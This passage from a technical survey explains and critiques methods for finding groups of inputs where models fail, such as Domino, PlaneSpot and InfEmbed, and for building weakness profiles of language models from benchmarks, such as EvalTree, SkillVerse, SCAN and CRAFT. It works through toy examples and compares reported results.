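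To describe a slice, Domino averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. For a slice of car interiors, this removes what all cars have in common. Domino then picks the best-matching phrase from a prepared list, which for one image collection contained 10,000 common words. On natural images with planted failures, the top phrase named the failing group 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of failure.

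### What the weight on errors does

Suppose a model has to decide whether a slip of paper is a receipt, and all twelve slips in the test are receipts. The model accepts the eight printed ones and rejects the four handwritten ones. Half of each kind lie on a dark table and half on a light one. The embedding has two numbers, one for the table (0 for dark, 3 for light) and one for the writing (0 for printed, 1 for handwritten), so the table affects distance more than the writing does.

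To keep the sums short, allow only two clusters, put each slip entirely in one of them, and fix the spread of both at 1. The logarithm of the formula then splits into parts that we can add up. A higher total is better, and the table leaves out a constant that is the same for both groupings:

| Part of the score | Grouped by table | Grouped by writing |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster shares (π) | −8.32 | −7.64 |
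| Embeddings | −1.33 | −13.50 |
| Correct labels | 0 | 0 |
| Predictions | −7.64γ | 0 |
| Total when γ is 1 | −17.29 | −21.14 |
| Total when γ is 10 | −86.0 | −21.1 |

Grouping by table keeps similar photographs together but mixes accepted and rejected slips in each cluster. Grouping by writing makes the predictions within each cluster uniform but mixes the tables. The table grouping scores higher when γ is below 1.5, and the writing grouping scores higher above that.

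A high weight can also create a cluster of unrelated inputs. Suppose the four rejected slips were printed like the rest, two on each table, with nothing in common except that the model rejected them. The switch would then come at 1.7, hardly later than before. With γ at 10, the formula would still put the four in one cluster, but no description would fit them.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments, which is less extreme than it looks here because their embeddings had up to 256 numbers and so counted for more in the total. They advise users to lower γ if the slices seem incoherent and raise it if the model isn't doing badly on them. Users who tune γ this way are choosing it by how convincing the output looks, so a held-out check becomes more important. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, used 60 clusters and a weight of 40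 for the car detector. Besides car interiors and racing cars, this produced slices of vintage trucks and police vehicles, and one slice whose images seemed to have nothing in common.

Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, recovered the failing group in 36% of 1,235 tests with planted failures, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Domino's mixture model helped most when the failing group was rare in training or had unreliable labels. When the failure came from a misleading correlation, such as neckties appearing mostly with glasses, the much simpler method of sorting examples by correct label and prediction did better. This makes sense because a model that relies on glasses to detect neckties will produce false positives that are mostly people in glasses.

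### PlaneSpot

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, solve the drowning-out problem by shrinking the embedding. Their method, PlaneSpot, reduces the last-layer activations of all the images in one class to a two-dimensional map. It draws the map with scvis, a tool from biology that researchers use to identify cell types.

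PlaneSpot rescales the map coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third number, the model's confidence in the correct class times a weight w. Two photographs that differ by 0.2 in both map coordinates have a squared distance of 0.08 on the map. If the model's confidence in the correct class is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, the third number adds 0.64 when w is 1, so errors have a large effect on the clusters.

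A Gaussian mixture model then clusters the images by their three numbers. PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, a formula that rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster with 10 errors in 20 images scores 5, so it ranks above a cluster with 20 errors in 100 images, which scores 4.

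PlaneSpot found 88% of the blind spots in SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues' own collection of synthetic images with planted blind spots, compared with 79% for Spotlight and 64% for Domino. On photographs from the COCO collection, PlaneSpot found 48%, Domino 38% and Spotlight 14%, even though the definition of success was looser. Domino did better than Spotlight on the photographs partly because its CLIP embeddings seem better suited to photographs than to drawings of squares and circles.

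### InfEmbed

A model can get two similar-looking images wrong for different reasons. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter notion of coherence, under which the errors in a slice should be "wrong for the same reason". Two errors count as having the same reason if the same training examples helped or harmed the model's predictions on both.

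Measuring this directly would mean removing each training example in turn and retraining the model. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. For a training example t and a test example a, the influence is

I(t, a) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(a).

The gradient ∇L measures how the loss on an example changes with each of the model's parameters, and the matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. E(a) is the list of every training example's influence on example a, which Wang and colleagues call the influence explanation of a. A slice is coherent if its members have similar influence explanations.

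These lists are as long as the training set, so clustering them directly is impractical. InfEmbed approximates H⁻¹ and compresses each gradient into an *influence embedding* v, usually of 100 numbers, so that I(t, a) ≈ v(t) · v(a). It then runs k-means on the test examples' influence embeddings.

The justification is a short proof that examples with similar influence embeddings also have similar explanations. For test examples a and b, the entries for training example t differ by v(t) · (v(a) − v(b)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this is at most ‖v(t)‖² times ‖v(a) − v(b)‖². Adding up over the training set gives

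‖E(a) − E(b)‖² ≤ C‖v(a) − v(b)‖²,

where C can be the sum of ‖v(t)‖² over all the training examples.

This proof concerns the estimated influences, so it guarantees nothing about what would happen if someone really retrained the model. The estimates assume that training found the parameters with the lowest possible loss, and that an approximation of H from part of the training data is good enough. The inequality also works in only one direction. Two errors may have similar explanations even if their influence embeddings are far apart, in which case k-means could split a group that belongs together. And C grows with the training set, so the guarantee may be loose. (Whether a shared influence amounts to a shared cause is a further question.)

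InfEmbed needs no separate weight on errors, because the gradient already depends on them. If we consider only the network's last layer and leave out H, the similarity of two examples is

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′).

x · x′ is the similarity of their activations. The list p holds the model's probability for each class, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For a real receipt that the model rejects with 90% confidence, y − p is (0.9, −0.9). The dot product of this with y − p for another real receipt, rejected with 80% confidence, is 1.44. With a receipt that the model correctly accepts with 95% confidence, the product is only 0.09, and with a non-receipt that it wrongly accepts with 90% confidence, it is −1.62. Clustering therefore tends to group errors of the same type and separate them from opposite errors.

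InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and failure type on the planted failures that Eyuboglu and colleagues created. In Wang and colleagues' version of the SpotCheck test, InfEmbed found 91% of the blind spots and PlaneSpot found 85%. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because Wang and colleagues report an uncertainty of 9 points for InfEmbed, and 15% of the groups it returned were false, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot.

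Their example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows how the stricter definition differs from ordinary coherence. One slice contained mainly images of vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that most hurt the model's performance on that slice all showed a clock hand, which looks a bit like a thin snake. A person who saw only the test images would probably have called the slice incoherent.

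In a test on 7,600 news articles, the classifier made 475 errors. InfEmbed produced nine slices containing 452 articles, on which the classifier was only 3% accurate, so these slices held about 92% of its errors. This is less impressive than it first appears, because InfEmbed used those errors to form the slices, so low accuracy was to be expected. In one slice of 139 articles, most had the label "science/technology" and the classifier predicted "business". The examples were about companies such as Google and Intel, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels were wrong.

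They also planted a failure in a model that estimates age groups from bone X-rays. They added a mark to every training image in the mid-puberty group but to none of the test images. InfEmbed returned a slice of mid-puberty test images, and about 80% of the most harmful training images carried the mark. This traces the failure to the right part of the training set but doesn't single out the mark, because every mid-puberty training image had it.

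The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Input for each example | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Last-layer activations and loss | Search for a region with high average loss | One weighted group at a time |
| Domino | Image–text embedding, correct label and prediction | Mixture model with a weight on labels and predictions | Ranked clusters, each with a phrase |
| PlaneSpot | Last-layer activations and confidence | Two-dimensional map, then a mixture model | Clusters ranked by error rate times number of errors |
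| InfEmbed | Gradient of the loss (also needs the training data) | Compression, then k-means | Clusters, each with its most harmful training examples |

All four use the errors to form the groups, so the error rate in a slice can greatly exaggerate how often the model fails on that kind of input. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people. An algorithm that returned only the misclassified 10% would make the model's accuracy on such images look like 0%.

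### Adding names and records

Three newer methods try to make slices easier to interpret or to find kinds of failure that image embeddings miss. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use only those predictions to choose a label.

CB-SLICE switches each predicted attribute on and off in the examples that the network got wrong and measures how much the final answer changes. It keeps the attributes with the largest effects and clusters the errors into slices by the network's predictions for those attributes. The fitting also includes a term that favors slices whose members share both the true and the predicted values. CB-SLICE describes each slice by listing the attributes that, if changed, would most affect an example's membership.

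The researchers tested it on four datasets with known failing groups. These were birds on unusual backgrounds (Waterbirds), men with blonde hair and women with heavy make-up (CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs), cats outdoors and dogs indoors (MetaShift), and pairs of digits to add (MNIST-Sum). The table gives precision-at-10, the share of a slice's ten top-ranked examples that belong to the failing group, for one of the two ways they trained the networks:

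| Dataset | k-means | Spotlight | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. It clustered only errors, among which a failing group is easier to find, and in every dataset the list of named attributes included the ones that defined the failing groups, such as the background or hair colour. Konforti and colleagues say the method needs complete and accurate attribute labels, so it shares the main weakness of searching recorded attributes. But its explanations are more informative than a bare list of attributes. For one slice of digit pairs, the explanation showed that the network was misidentifying a 3 on the right as a 2.

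Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, apply Domino's mixture model to medical records. They embed a chest X-ray, the radiologist's report and the image's technical metadata, then join the three embeddings together. To describe a slice, they look for words that are more common in its records than in those of correctly classified patients. They planted three kinds of failure in classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public X-ray collection, and ran each test 100 times. Mean precision-at-10 was:

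| Embedding | Misleading correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |

Extra information helped in some cases, but when the labels were wrong, using everything was worse than using the image alone. The 0.909 is also less useful than it looks, because the rare group consisted of X-rays taken from the side. The metadata recorded the view direction, so an ordinary attribute search could have found the group.

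*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Apple researchers, largely abandons clustering. It is designed to find failures on individual objects, such as a bicycle that a detector misses because a person is standing in front of it. One photograph may contain ten objects, and an embedding of the whole image doesn't show which one the detector missed.

GH-ESD first uses a language model to write possible descriptions of difficult objects, partly from general knowledge and partly from captions of the images. A model that handles both images and text then scores how well each object fits each description, from 0 to 1. GH-ESD keeps a description if the error rate rises with this score, which it measures by fitting lines to small runs of objects with similar scores and taking the steepest slope. A steep slope in a small run could arise by chance, but a rank-correlation test gave almost the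 same overall result (an F1 of 0.78 instead of 0.77), and this result held after correcting for the number of descriptions.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, roads and faces. Experts defined 21 failing groups for object detection and another 21 for segmentation, the task of outlining objects. Annotators spent 1,500 hours finding the members of these groups. On detection, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73. HiBug2, which searches combinations of automatically generated tags, reached 0.63, and FACTS, an adapted embedding method, reached 0.28.

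The gap to FACTS makes embeddings look weaker than they are, because the researchers had to mark a whole image as wrong if the detector made any error in it. The benchmark is also easier than real use. Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' predictions outside the defined groups with the right answers, so no other errors could mislead the search. The comparison with HiBug2 is fairer, and the advantage there was largest when the measure used the top ten or twenty examples. With the top five examples and the same language model behind both methods, the scores were 0.78 and 0.77.

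### Properties the embedding leaves out

If an embedding doesn't separate handwritten from printed receipts, clustering by similarity can't separate them either. Weighting errors heavily may still group the misread handwritten receipts together, as in the second version of the toy example, but the slice will also include any unrelated errors of the same type.

The choice of embedding therefore matters a lot. On Domino's planted failures in photographs, embeddings from CLIP or another large image model beat the audited network's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points in precision-at-10. The network's activations did much better when the failure came from a misleading correlation. This is plausible because a network that relies on glasses to detect neckties must represent glasses, but it is unlikely to represent a rare type of tie that it never learned to recognise.

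But a network can also represent the misleading feature at the expense of everything else. d'Eon and colleagues expect this for a bird classifier that has learned to rely on the background. Its last layer would mostly represent land and water, so Spotlight couldn't do much to separate the types of bird. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained separate embeddings on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

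Blind spots that involve relations between things are also harder to find. In the SpotCheck tests, all four methods that Plumb and colleagues compared were less likely to find a blind spot if its definition included whether a square was above the middle of the image. The descriptions in GH-ESD can express such relations, but only if the language model proposes them and the image model can recognise them.

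### The number of clusters and the size of the group

If there are too few clusters, different kinds of failure end up in the same one. Plumb and colleagues found that this kind of merging explained a large part of what all four methods got wrong, and that every method found a smaller share of the blind spots as the number of blind spots rose from one to three. Too many clusters can split one kind of failure into groups too small to judge.

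Each method offers a way to choose the number of clusters. PlaneSpot uses an information criterion. A variant of InfEmbed keeps splitting clusters until it finds one below a chosen accuracy and above a chosen size. Konforti and colleagues suggest adding clusters until CB-SLICE's fitting error levels off. On MNIST-Sum, this happened at five to ten clusters, the same range where the method's precision levelled off. The match is encouraging, but they report it for only one artificial dataset.

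A method's measured quality can depend heavily on its settings and the test conditions. Domino's precision-at-10 on Waterbirds is 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison and between 0.53 and 0.72 in Konforti and colleagues'. The audited networks may differ as well as the settings, so the cause of the gap is unclear. D'Eon and colleagues say that the poor results for Spotlight in the Domino paper don't match their own experience, and they suspect an unsuitable search setting. In practice, the true failing groups are unknown, so users can't tune the settings against them. A single best setting may not even exist, since Plumb and colleagues found that two settings of Spotlight with nearly the same average result found different blind spots.

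Small groups are the hardest to find, because they contribute little to the quantity that the algorithm maximises. In the toy example, a third of the slips were handwritten, and the algorithm grouped slips by writing once γ exceeded 1.5. If only 4% were handwritten, as among the 1,000 receipts, γ would have to exceed about 3.5. At 1% it would have to exceed 8.6, and at 0.5% nearly 15. Below those values, the algorithm puts the handwritten slips into the large groups defined by the table. More clusters would help, since the algorithm would no longer have to choose between table and writing, but it could also use them to divide the large groups further.

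Other designs disadvantage small groups in different ways. With Spotlight's 2% minimum, a region in a set of 50,000 images must have a total weight of at least 1,000, so a failing group of 100 images can supply at most a tenth of that weight. PlaneSpot ranks a cluster of 10 images that the model gets all wrong, which scores 10, below a cluster of 1,000 images with a 15% error rate, which scores 22.5.

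Liu and colleagues saw the effect in their test with wrong labels, where the planted group made up 20% of 300 test images. With metadata alone, more than half the runs produced no valid slice, which they attribute partly to the mixture model's bias toward larger clusters. Raising the group's share to 30% improved the results for every embedding. In a single preliminary run where the group made up 5% of the images, clustering only the misclassified images more than doubled precision for every embedding except metadata alone.

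## Describing a language model's weaknesses from benchmark results

The embedding of a question mostly reflects its subject and wording, so clustering questions by their embeddings can separate ones that need the same skill. Suppose a test asks how many ways there are to pick two marbles from a bag of eight, how much the eight marbles weigh, and how many handshakes take place when eight people all shake hands. The two marble questions share most of their words. But picking marbles and counting handshakes need the same calculation, with the same answer of 28, and a model that can't do it will fail on both. Researchers describing a language model's weaknesses therefore often group questions by the skill they need.

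Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, inferred the skills behind about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks. Many skills appeared in several benchmarks, so the researchers could pool questions on the same skill from different benchmarks. The overall accuracies of three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, differed by only 0.4%. But Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

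### Three requirements for a weakness profile

A *weakness profile* is a list of plain-language descriptions of the skills on which a model scores poorly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, set three requirements for a good one:

- **Low performance.** The model should score poorly on new questions that need each listed skill.
- **Coverage.** The list should include as many as possible of the weaknesses that the benchmark can reveal.
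- **Suitable granularity.** No description should be too broad to act on or so narrow that it fits only a few questions.

A profile can easily meet one requirement by giving up another, and still not help a developer. For example, a profile with the single entry "doing mathematics" covers every failure on a mathematics test. If a profile instead has one entry for each missed question, the model's performance is very low on every entry.

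The user also has to say what counts as poor, which Zeng and colleagues do with an accuracy threshold τ. A high threshold returns general areas for improvement, while a low one returns only extreme failures. This differs from the definition of a blind spot, which requires a comparison with similar inputs. On MATH, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions right on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. The model dates from 2024, and current models may have a different gap or none. The 26-point gap might also only mean that the trigonometry questions in MATH are harder. Comparing several models on the same skill, as Moayeri and colleagues did with molar mass, deals with this problem better, because a question that is hard for every model lowers all the scores.

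### How EvalTree builds a tree of skills

EvalTree turns a benchmark into a tree. The root contains all the questions, each branch contains questions that need a narrower skill, and each leaf is a single question. Building the tree takes four stages.

**Annotation.** A language model, GPT-4o mini by default, reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase describing the skill required. Its instructions are to make the phrase specific but leave out the details of the question. For the handshake question, a good phrase would be "counting unordered pairs".

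**Embedding.** An off-the-shelf model computes an embedding from each phrase alone, so the embeddings for the marbles and the handshakes should now be close together.

**Recursive clustering.** Starting at the root, the program runs k-means on the embeddings with every number of clusters from 2 to 10. It keeps the version with the best silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. For one question, let a be its average distance to the other questions in its cluster, and b its average distance to the questions in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette value is

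s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, then s is 0.6. A negative value means the question is closer to another cluster than to its own. The silhouette score of a clustering is the average of s over all questions. Each cluster in the best version becomes a branch, and the program repeats the process inside it. If no version has a positive score, the program stops dividing and attaches the questions directly as leaves.

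**Description.** The program then works from the leaves upward. Each leaf keeps its own phrase. At every branching point, the language model summarises the descriptions immediately below in one new phrase, with instructions to cover all of them and add nothing.

These stages don't use the answers of the model under test, so one tree can serve any number of models. Unlike Domino and the other clustering methods that use errors to form groups, EvalTree groups questions without using scores. However, it can find only failures that correspond to the annotated skills. If a model fails whenever a question is longer than 300 words, for example, those failures will be scattered across the tree.

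### Extracting the weak nodes

Once every node in the tree has a score, EvalTree searches from the root downward for nodes where accuracy is significantly below τ. It uses a one-sided binomial test, which calculates the probability that a model with a true accuracy of τ would get so few questions right.

Suppose τ is 55% and a trigonometry node has 60 questions, of which the model gets 24 right. A model with 55% accuracy would get 33 right on average, and the probability that it would get 24 or fewer is about 0.014. This is below the limit of 0.05, so the node passes the test for a weakness.

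EvalTree doesn't report the node yet. It also requires every child node with at least 20 questions to pass the same test. Suppose the trigonometry node has two children:

| Node | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometry | 60 | 24 | 40% | 0.014 |
| Right triangles | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.87 |
| Other triangles | 40 | 11 | 27.5% | below 0.001 |

The model does well on right triangles, so "trigonometry" would be too broad a description, and the search goes deeper. It reports "other triangles" if that node and all its sufficiently large children pass. It then does not search below that node, so no question counts toward two entries in the profile.

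Under the 20-question rule, a child with 19 questions can't stop its parent from being reported as a weakness, even if the model answers all 19 correctly. If the right-triangle node were like that and the model got 5 of the other 41 trigonometry questions right, the parent's score would be 24 out of 60. EvalTree would then report all of trigonometry as a weakness, even though the model made no mistakes on right triangles, which make up nearly a third of the questions.

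An evenly spread weakness can disappear altogether. Suppose the same 60 questions fall into three children of 20, and the model gets 8 right in each. Accuracy is 40% everywhere, but 8 out of 20 gives a p-value of 0.13, because a group that small needs 6 or fewer correct answers to pass. None of the children passes, so they all block the parent, and EvalTree reports neither the parent nor the children. It might instead report some fragment further down, since the minimum size for an entry is only five questions and five wrong answers out of five would pass. Raising τ to about 61% would bring back the whole node. Users would do well to try several thresholds and look at the tree as well as the list. (Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of nodes tested either, which makes false entries more likely.)

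They checked whether weak nodes stay weak on held-out questions. To place a new question in the tree, the program embeds its skill phrase and moves down from the root, choosing the branch with the nearest cluster centre each time. On four benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge, programming and ordinary chat, the model's accuracy or win rate on new questions placed in weak nodes was generally below τ. Lowering τ generally selected questions on which the model did even worse, though the results became erratic when few questions fell in the weak nodes.

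### TextDiff and QualEval

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other ways of producing a profile. One of them, TextDiff, adapts a method from *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022). That method searches for a description that is true of one collection of texts more often than of another. In TextDiff, the two collections are 50 questions the model got wrong and 50 it got right. GPT-4o reads all 100 and proposes 20 skills in which the model may be weak. GPT-4o mini then decides which questions in the whole set need each skill, and TextDiff keeps the skills on which the model scores lowest.

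A sample of 50 failures will contain little evidence of a rare blind spot. If a model has 50% accuracy overall and gets every question wrong in a group that makes up 1% of the questions, that group supplies 2% of the failures. TextDiff's sample would include about one example from it.

QualEval, which Murahari and colleagues published in 2024, starts with the whole benchmark. A language model lists the skills needed for batches of 20 questions, then merges the lists until 20 skills remain. It scores the relevance of each skill to each question from 1 to 5. An optimisation program then assigns every question to exactly two skills. It maximises the total relevance of these assignments while keeping the number of questions per skill roughly proportional to that skill's total relevance. Questions that need only one skill are therefore given a second, while those that need three lose one. Zeng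 and colleagues used their own version of QualEval in the comparison because the original code wasn't yet public.

In the test of low performance, each method built its profiles from 4,000 MATH questions or 8,000 conversations from WildChat10K, a collection of real requests to chatbots. The researchers then measured performance on 1,000 other questions or 2,000 other conversations, using GPT-4o mini to decide which of these needed each listed skill. For MATH, they profiled two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, a family of open models. For WildChat10K, the score was how often GPT-4o mini preferred a small Llama model's answer to a small Gemma model's. In every comparison, scores were lower on the skills in EvalTree's profiles than on those in TextDiff's or QualEval's.

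The size of the advantage is harder to judge. For each minimum profile length, the researchers plotted the lowest average that any of a method's profiles reached on the test questions. This favours a method with more profiles, and EvalTree may well have had more, since changing its threshold can change which weaknesses it lists without changing how many. But TextDiff also had an advantage, because it chose its weaknesses with the same question-matching procedure that the researchers used to mark them.

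The profiles for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which got 48.7% of the MATH test questions right, illustrate the curves. TextDiff's ten entries included trigonometric equations, where accuracy on the test questions was 11%, but also matrices and determinants, which are hardly a weakness because accuracy there was 60%, above the model's average. One of QualEval's entries, "employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies", could describe almost any mathematics question, and accuracy there was 48.9%. EvalTree's entries included polynomial equations with complex roots, where accuracy was 17%, and recursive relationships and sequences, where it was 25%.

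### Recovering planted weaknesses

To measure coverage, Zeng and colleagues also planted weaknesses in invented results. For each benchmark they wrote ten descriptions, such as "Analyzing quadratic inequalities through factoring", and had GPT-4o mini find the questions that fit each one. They then drew a right or wrong result for every MATH question at random. The probability of a right answer was

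0.7 × dᵐ,

where m is the number of planted weaknesses that apply to the question, and d sets how severe they are. With d at 0.2, the imaginary model gets 70% of unaffected questions right, 14% of those with one weakness, and 2.8% of those with two.

They measured success by the overlap between the questions. Precision is the share of a found weakness's questions that belong to any planted weakness, averaged over the profile. Recall is the share of a planted weakness's questions that the profile covers, averaged over the ten. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For ten-entry profiles on MATH with d at 0.2, the results were:

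| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

QualEval's near-perfect recall is easy to reach, because ten very broad skills cover most of a mathematics test. EvalTree had somewhat lower recall but much higher precision. For example, one planted weakness involved Vieta's formulas, which relate the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots. EvalTree named the formulas, while TextDiff and QualEval returned general descriptions of polynomials and equations. On both benchmarks, over most profile lengths and settings, EvalTree's F1 was higher than the best F1 that either of the other methods reached at any length.

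EvalTree's list was still far from ideal. Four of its ten entries were about factorisation or prime numbers, in slightly different words. The nodes contained different questions, but a reader would take them for one or two weaknesses. Another entry lumped together algebraic, quadratic and probability equations. The planted weaknesses were skills that GPT-4o mini could recognise, so the test suited methods that look for such skills and didn't measure how well EvalTree would find other kinds of failure.

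EvalTree also required much less language model use. With 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff required about 20 times as much as EvalTree, and QualEval about 8 times as much. EvalTree makes one call to annotate each question and one to describe each branching point, and there are fewer branching points than questions. TextDiff makes a separate call for each proposed weakness on each question, so 20 weaknesses and 4,000 questions require 80,000 calls. QualEval makes one scoring call per question, but each reply includes a written reason for all 20 scores. A longer profile increases language model use for TextDiff and QualEval, but not for EvalTree.

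### Grouping critiques, tags and grading criteria

EvalTree records one result for a whole question, which works well when there is a single right answer. A travel plan can have the right number of cities, a dull tone and a mistake about geography all at once. Three other methods divide the evaluation more finely or start from a different set of labels:

| Method | What it groups | Score of a group | How a language model can distort it |
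|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | A skill phrase for each question | Share of questions answered correctly, or win rate | By naming the wrong skill |
| SkillVerse | Single judgments from critiques of the answers | Share of favourable judgments | By overlooking or misjudging part of an answer |
| SCAN | Tags for task, topic, style and so on | Average score on questions with the tag | By misplacing a tag, or writing or marking a question badly |
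| CRAFT | A skill phrase for each grading criterion | Share of criteria met | By misreading or misapplying a criterion |

*SkillVerse* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a critique comparing two models' answers. Ordinary programs check the requirements that don't need judgment, such as word counts and forbidden words, and pass the results to the critic. SkillVerse then splits each critique into statements such as "Model A failed to write in an engaging tone". It embeds only the task in each statement, here writing in an engaging tone, and repeatedly merges the two closest groups of tasks until they form one tree. The user can cut the tree near the top for broad skills or lower down for narrow ones.

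In tests on older models, GPT-4o did 6 percentage points worse than its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo at writing database queries and 9 points worse at processing files. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same family on more than 95% of skills, but sometimes did worse at meeting word counts or at including or avoiding particular phrases. A model's profile also helped predict failures on new tasks. Given a profile of Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o suggested untested tasks on which Gemini might do badly. People wrote 150 prompts for each task selected, and Gemini succeeded on 55% of them on average. When GPT-4o suggested tasks without the performance data, Gemini succeeded on 77%.

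The scores depend heavily on the critic. When Tian and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o critique the same 1,000 pairs of answers, their judgments had a correlation of 0.65, which the researchers call moderately strong. At that level, one critic's judgments account for only about 42% of the variation in the other's. A critic may also be more likely to mention failures than successes. Suppose a model gets the tone right in 90 of 100 answers, and the critic mentions all 10 failures but only 30 of the successes. SkillVerse would then report a 75% success rate for tone, when the true rate is 90%.

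People also checked the clustering by rating the similarity of pairs of tasks from 1 to 5. Their ratings matched the clusters about 90% of the time, both for pairs that belonged together and for pairs that didn't. But this figure excludes every rating of 3, which reduced the total from 1,590 to 993. The excluded pairs are likely to be the hardest for a clustering algorithm too.

In *SCAN*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) begin with labels and then write questions to match. People draw up a small starting taxonomy for each of six domains, such as coding or writing. GPT-4o tags a large collection of real user requests, and a language model adds the new tags to the taxonomy one by one. At each level, it matches the tag to an existing one, places it beside the tags there, or moves it under one of them. Other models then combine material from real requests into new questions for each tag, and further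 models check the questions' quality and tags. The final set has 3,343 questions and 2,082 tags, with at least 19 questions for every tag.

Wang and colleagues say that EvalTree doesn't deal with the sample size needed for a reliable score. That is a little unfair, since EvalTree does have minimum sizes, but unlike SCAN it can't write more questions for a skill that the benchmark barely covers. SCAN's minimum of 19 questions per tag is still small. If each question were marked right or wrong and a model got half of them right, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points. The minimum also implies that the average question has about 12 tags, so a single failure can lower the scores of many tags.

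In SCAN's evaluation of 21 models, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B ranked first overall but seventh at role play. It ranked second in technical engineering, where it came first in computer science and eleventh in bioengineering. The bioengineering rank may not reflect a real weakness, because it also depends on the number of questions and on the language model that marks the answers. SCAN improves the marking by first comparing several models' answers to each question and deriving weighted criteria from the differences. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, this raised agreement with people from 57% to 70% when choosing the better of two answers.

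*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses grading criteria that experts have already written. The criteria come from PRBench, which has 1,161 finance and legal prompts with 20,443 criteria, such as whether an answer cites the right statute. A language model turns each prompt and criterion into a description of the skill required. CRAFT groups these descriptions into small clusters with k-means, and a language model builds a tree above them by writing broader headings and assigning the clusters to them, level by level. Another language model decides whether each answer meets each criterion. CRAFT then selects the nodes of the tree with low pass rates, raising the pass-rate threshold until it has as many nodes as the user wants.

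Marking each criterion separately, rather than giving the whole answer a single mark, can distinguish an answer that starts with the wrong figure from one that makes an arithmetic mistake. But a node needs only 31 criteria to qualify, and the average prompt has almost 18. In principle, a node's criteria could come from only two or three answers, and a model that misunderstood one prompt could fail many criteria as a result.

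Gupta and colleagues tested the profiles by using them to choose training data for four small open models in each of the two fields. In seven of the eight cases, models trained on CRAFT's choices had a higher average score than those trained on EvalTree's, by about 1 to 6.5 points. In the remaining case, EvalTree led by 0.6 points. The reported uncertainty comes from repeatedly sampling the trained models' answers, so it leaves out variation between training runs. This omission matters most for the small margins. Better training results are also only indirect evidence that CRAFT identified the weaknesses correctly.

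### How annotation errors change a profile

All these methods rely on a language model to label what a question, an answer or a criterion involves. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few human checks of such labels. It used GPT-4o mini to list the skills needed for 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, then clustered the 13,276 different skill names into 100 groups. Three people with engineering degrees checked 780 question-skill pairs, and a majority agreed that the question needed the skill in 652 of them (83.6%).

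Errors at that rate usually make a weakness look milder. Suppose a model correctly answers 20% of the questions that need a skill and 80% of all others. If 16.4% of the questions labeled with that skill don't need it, the model's accuracy on the labeled group will be about 30%. That gap is still obvious, but a smaller one could drop below the threshold. The human check also can't measure how many questions lack a label they should have, because the annotators saw only pairings that GPT-4o mini had made.

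A mislabelled question can also distort EvalTree's results because each question has only one phrase and one place in the tree. Arda and colleagues found an average of 2.9 skills per question when they asked for a full list. A question that needs both trigonometry and complex numbers has to go under one of them or a mixture of the two. If the model fails because of the complex numbers, the failure may count against trigonometry.

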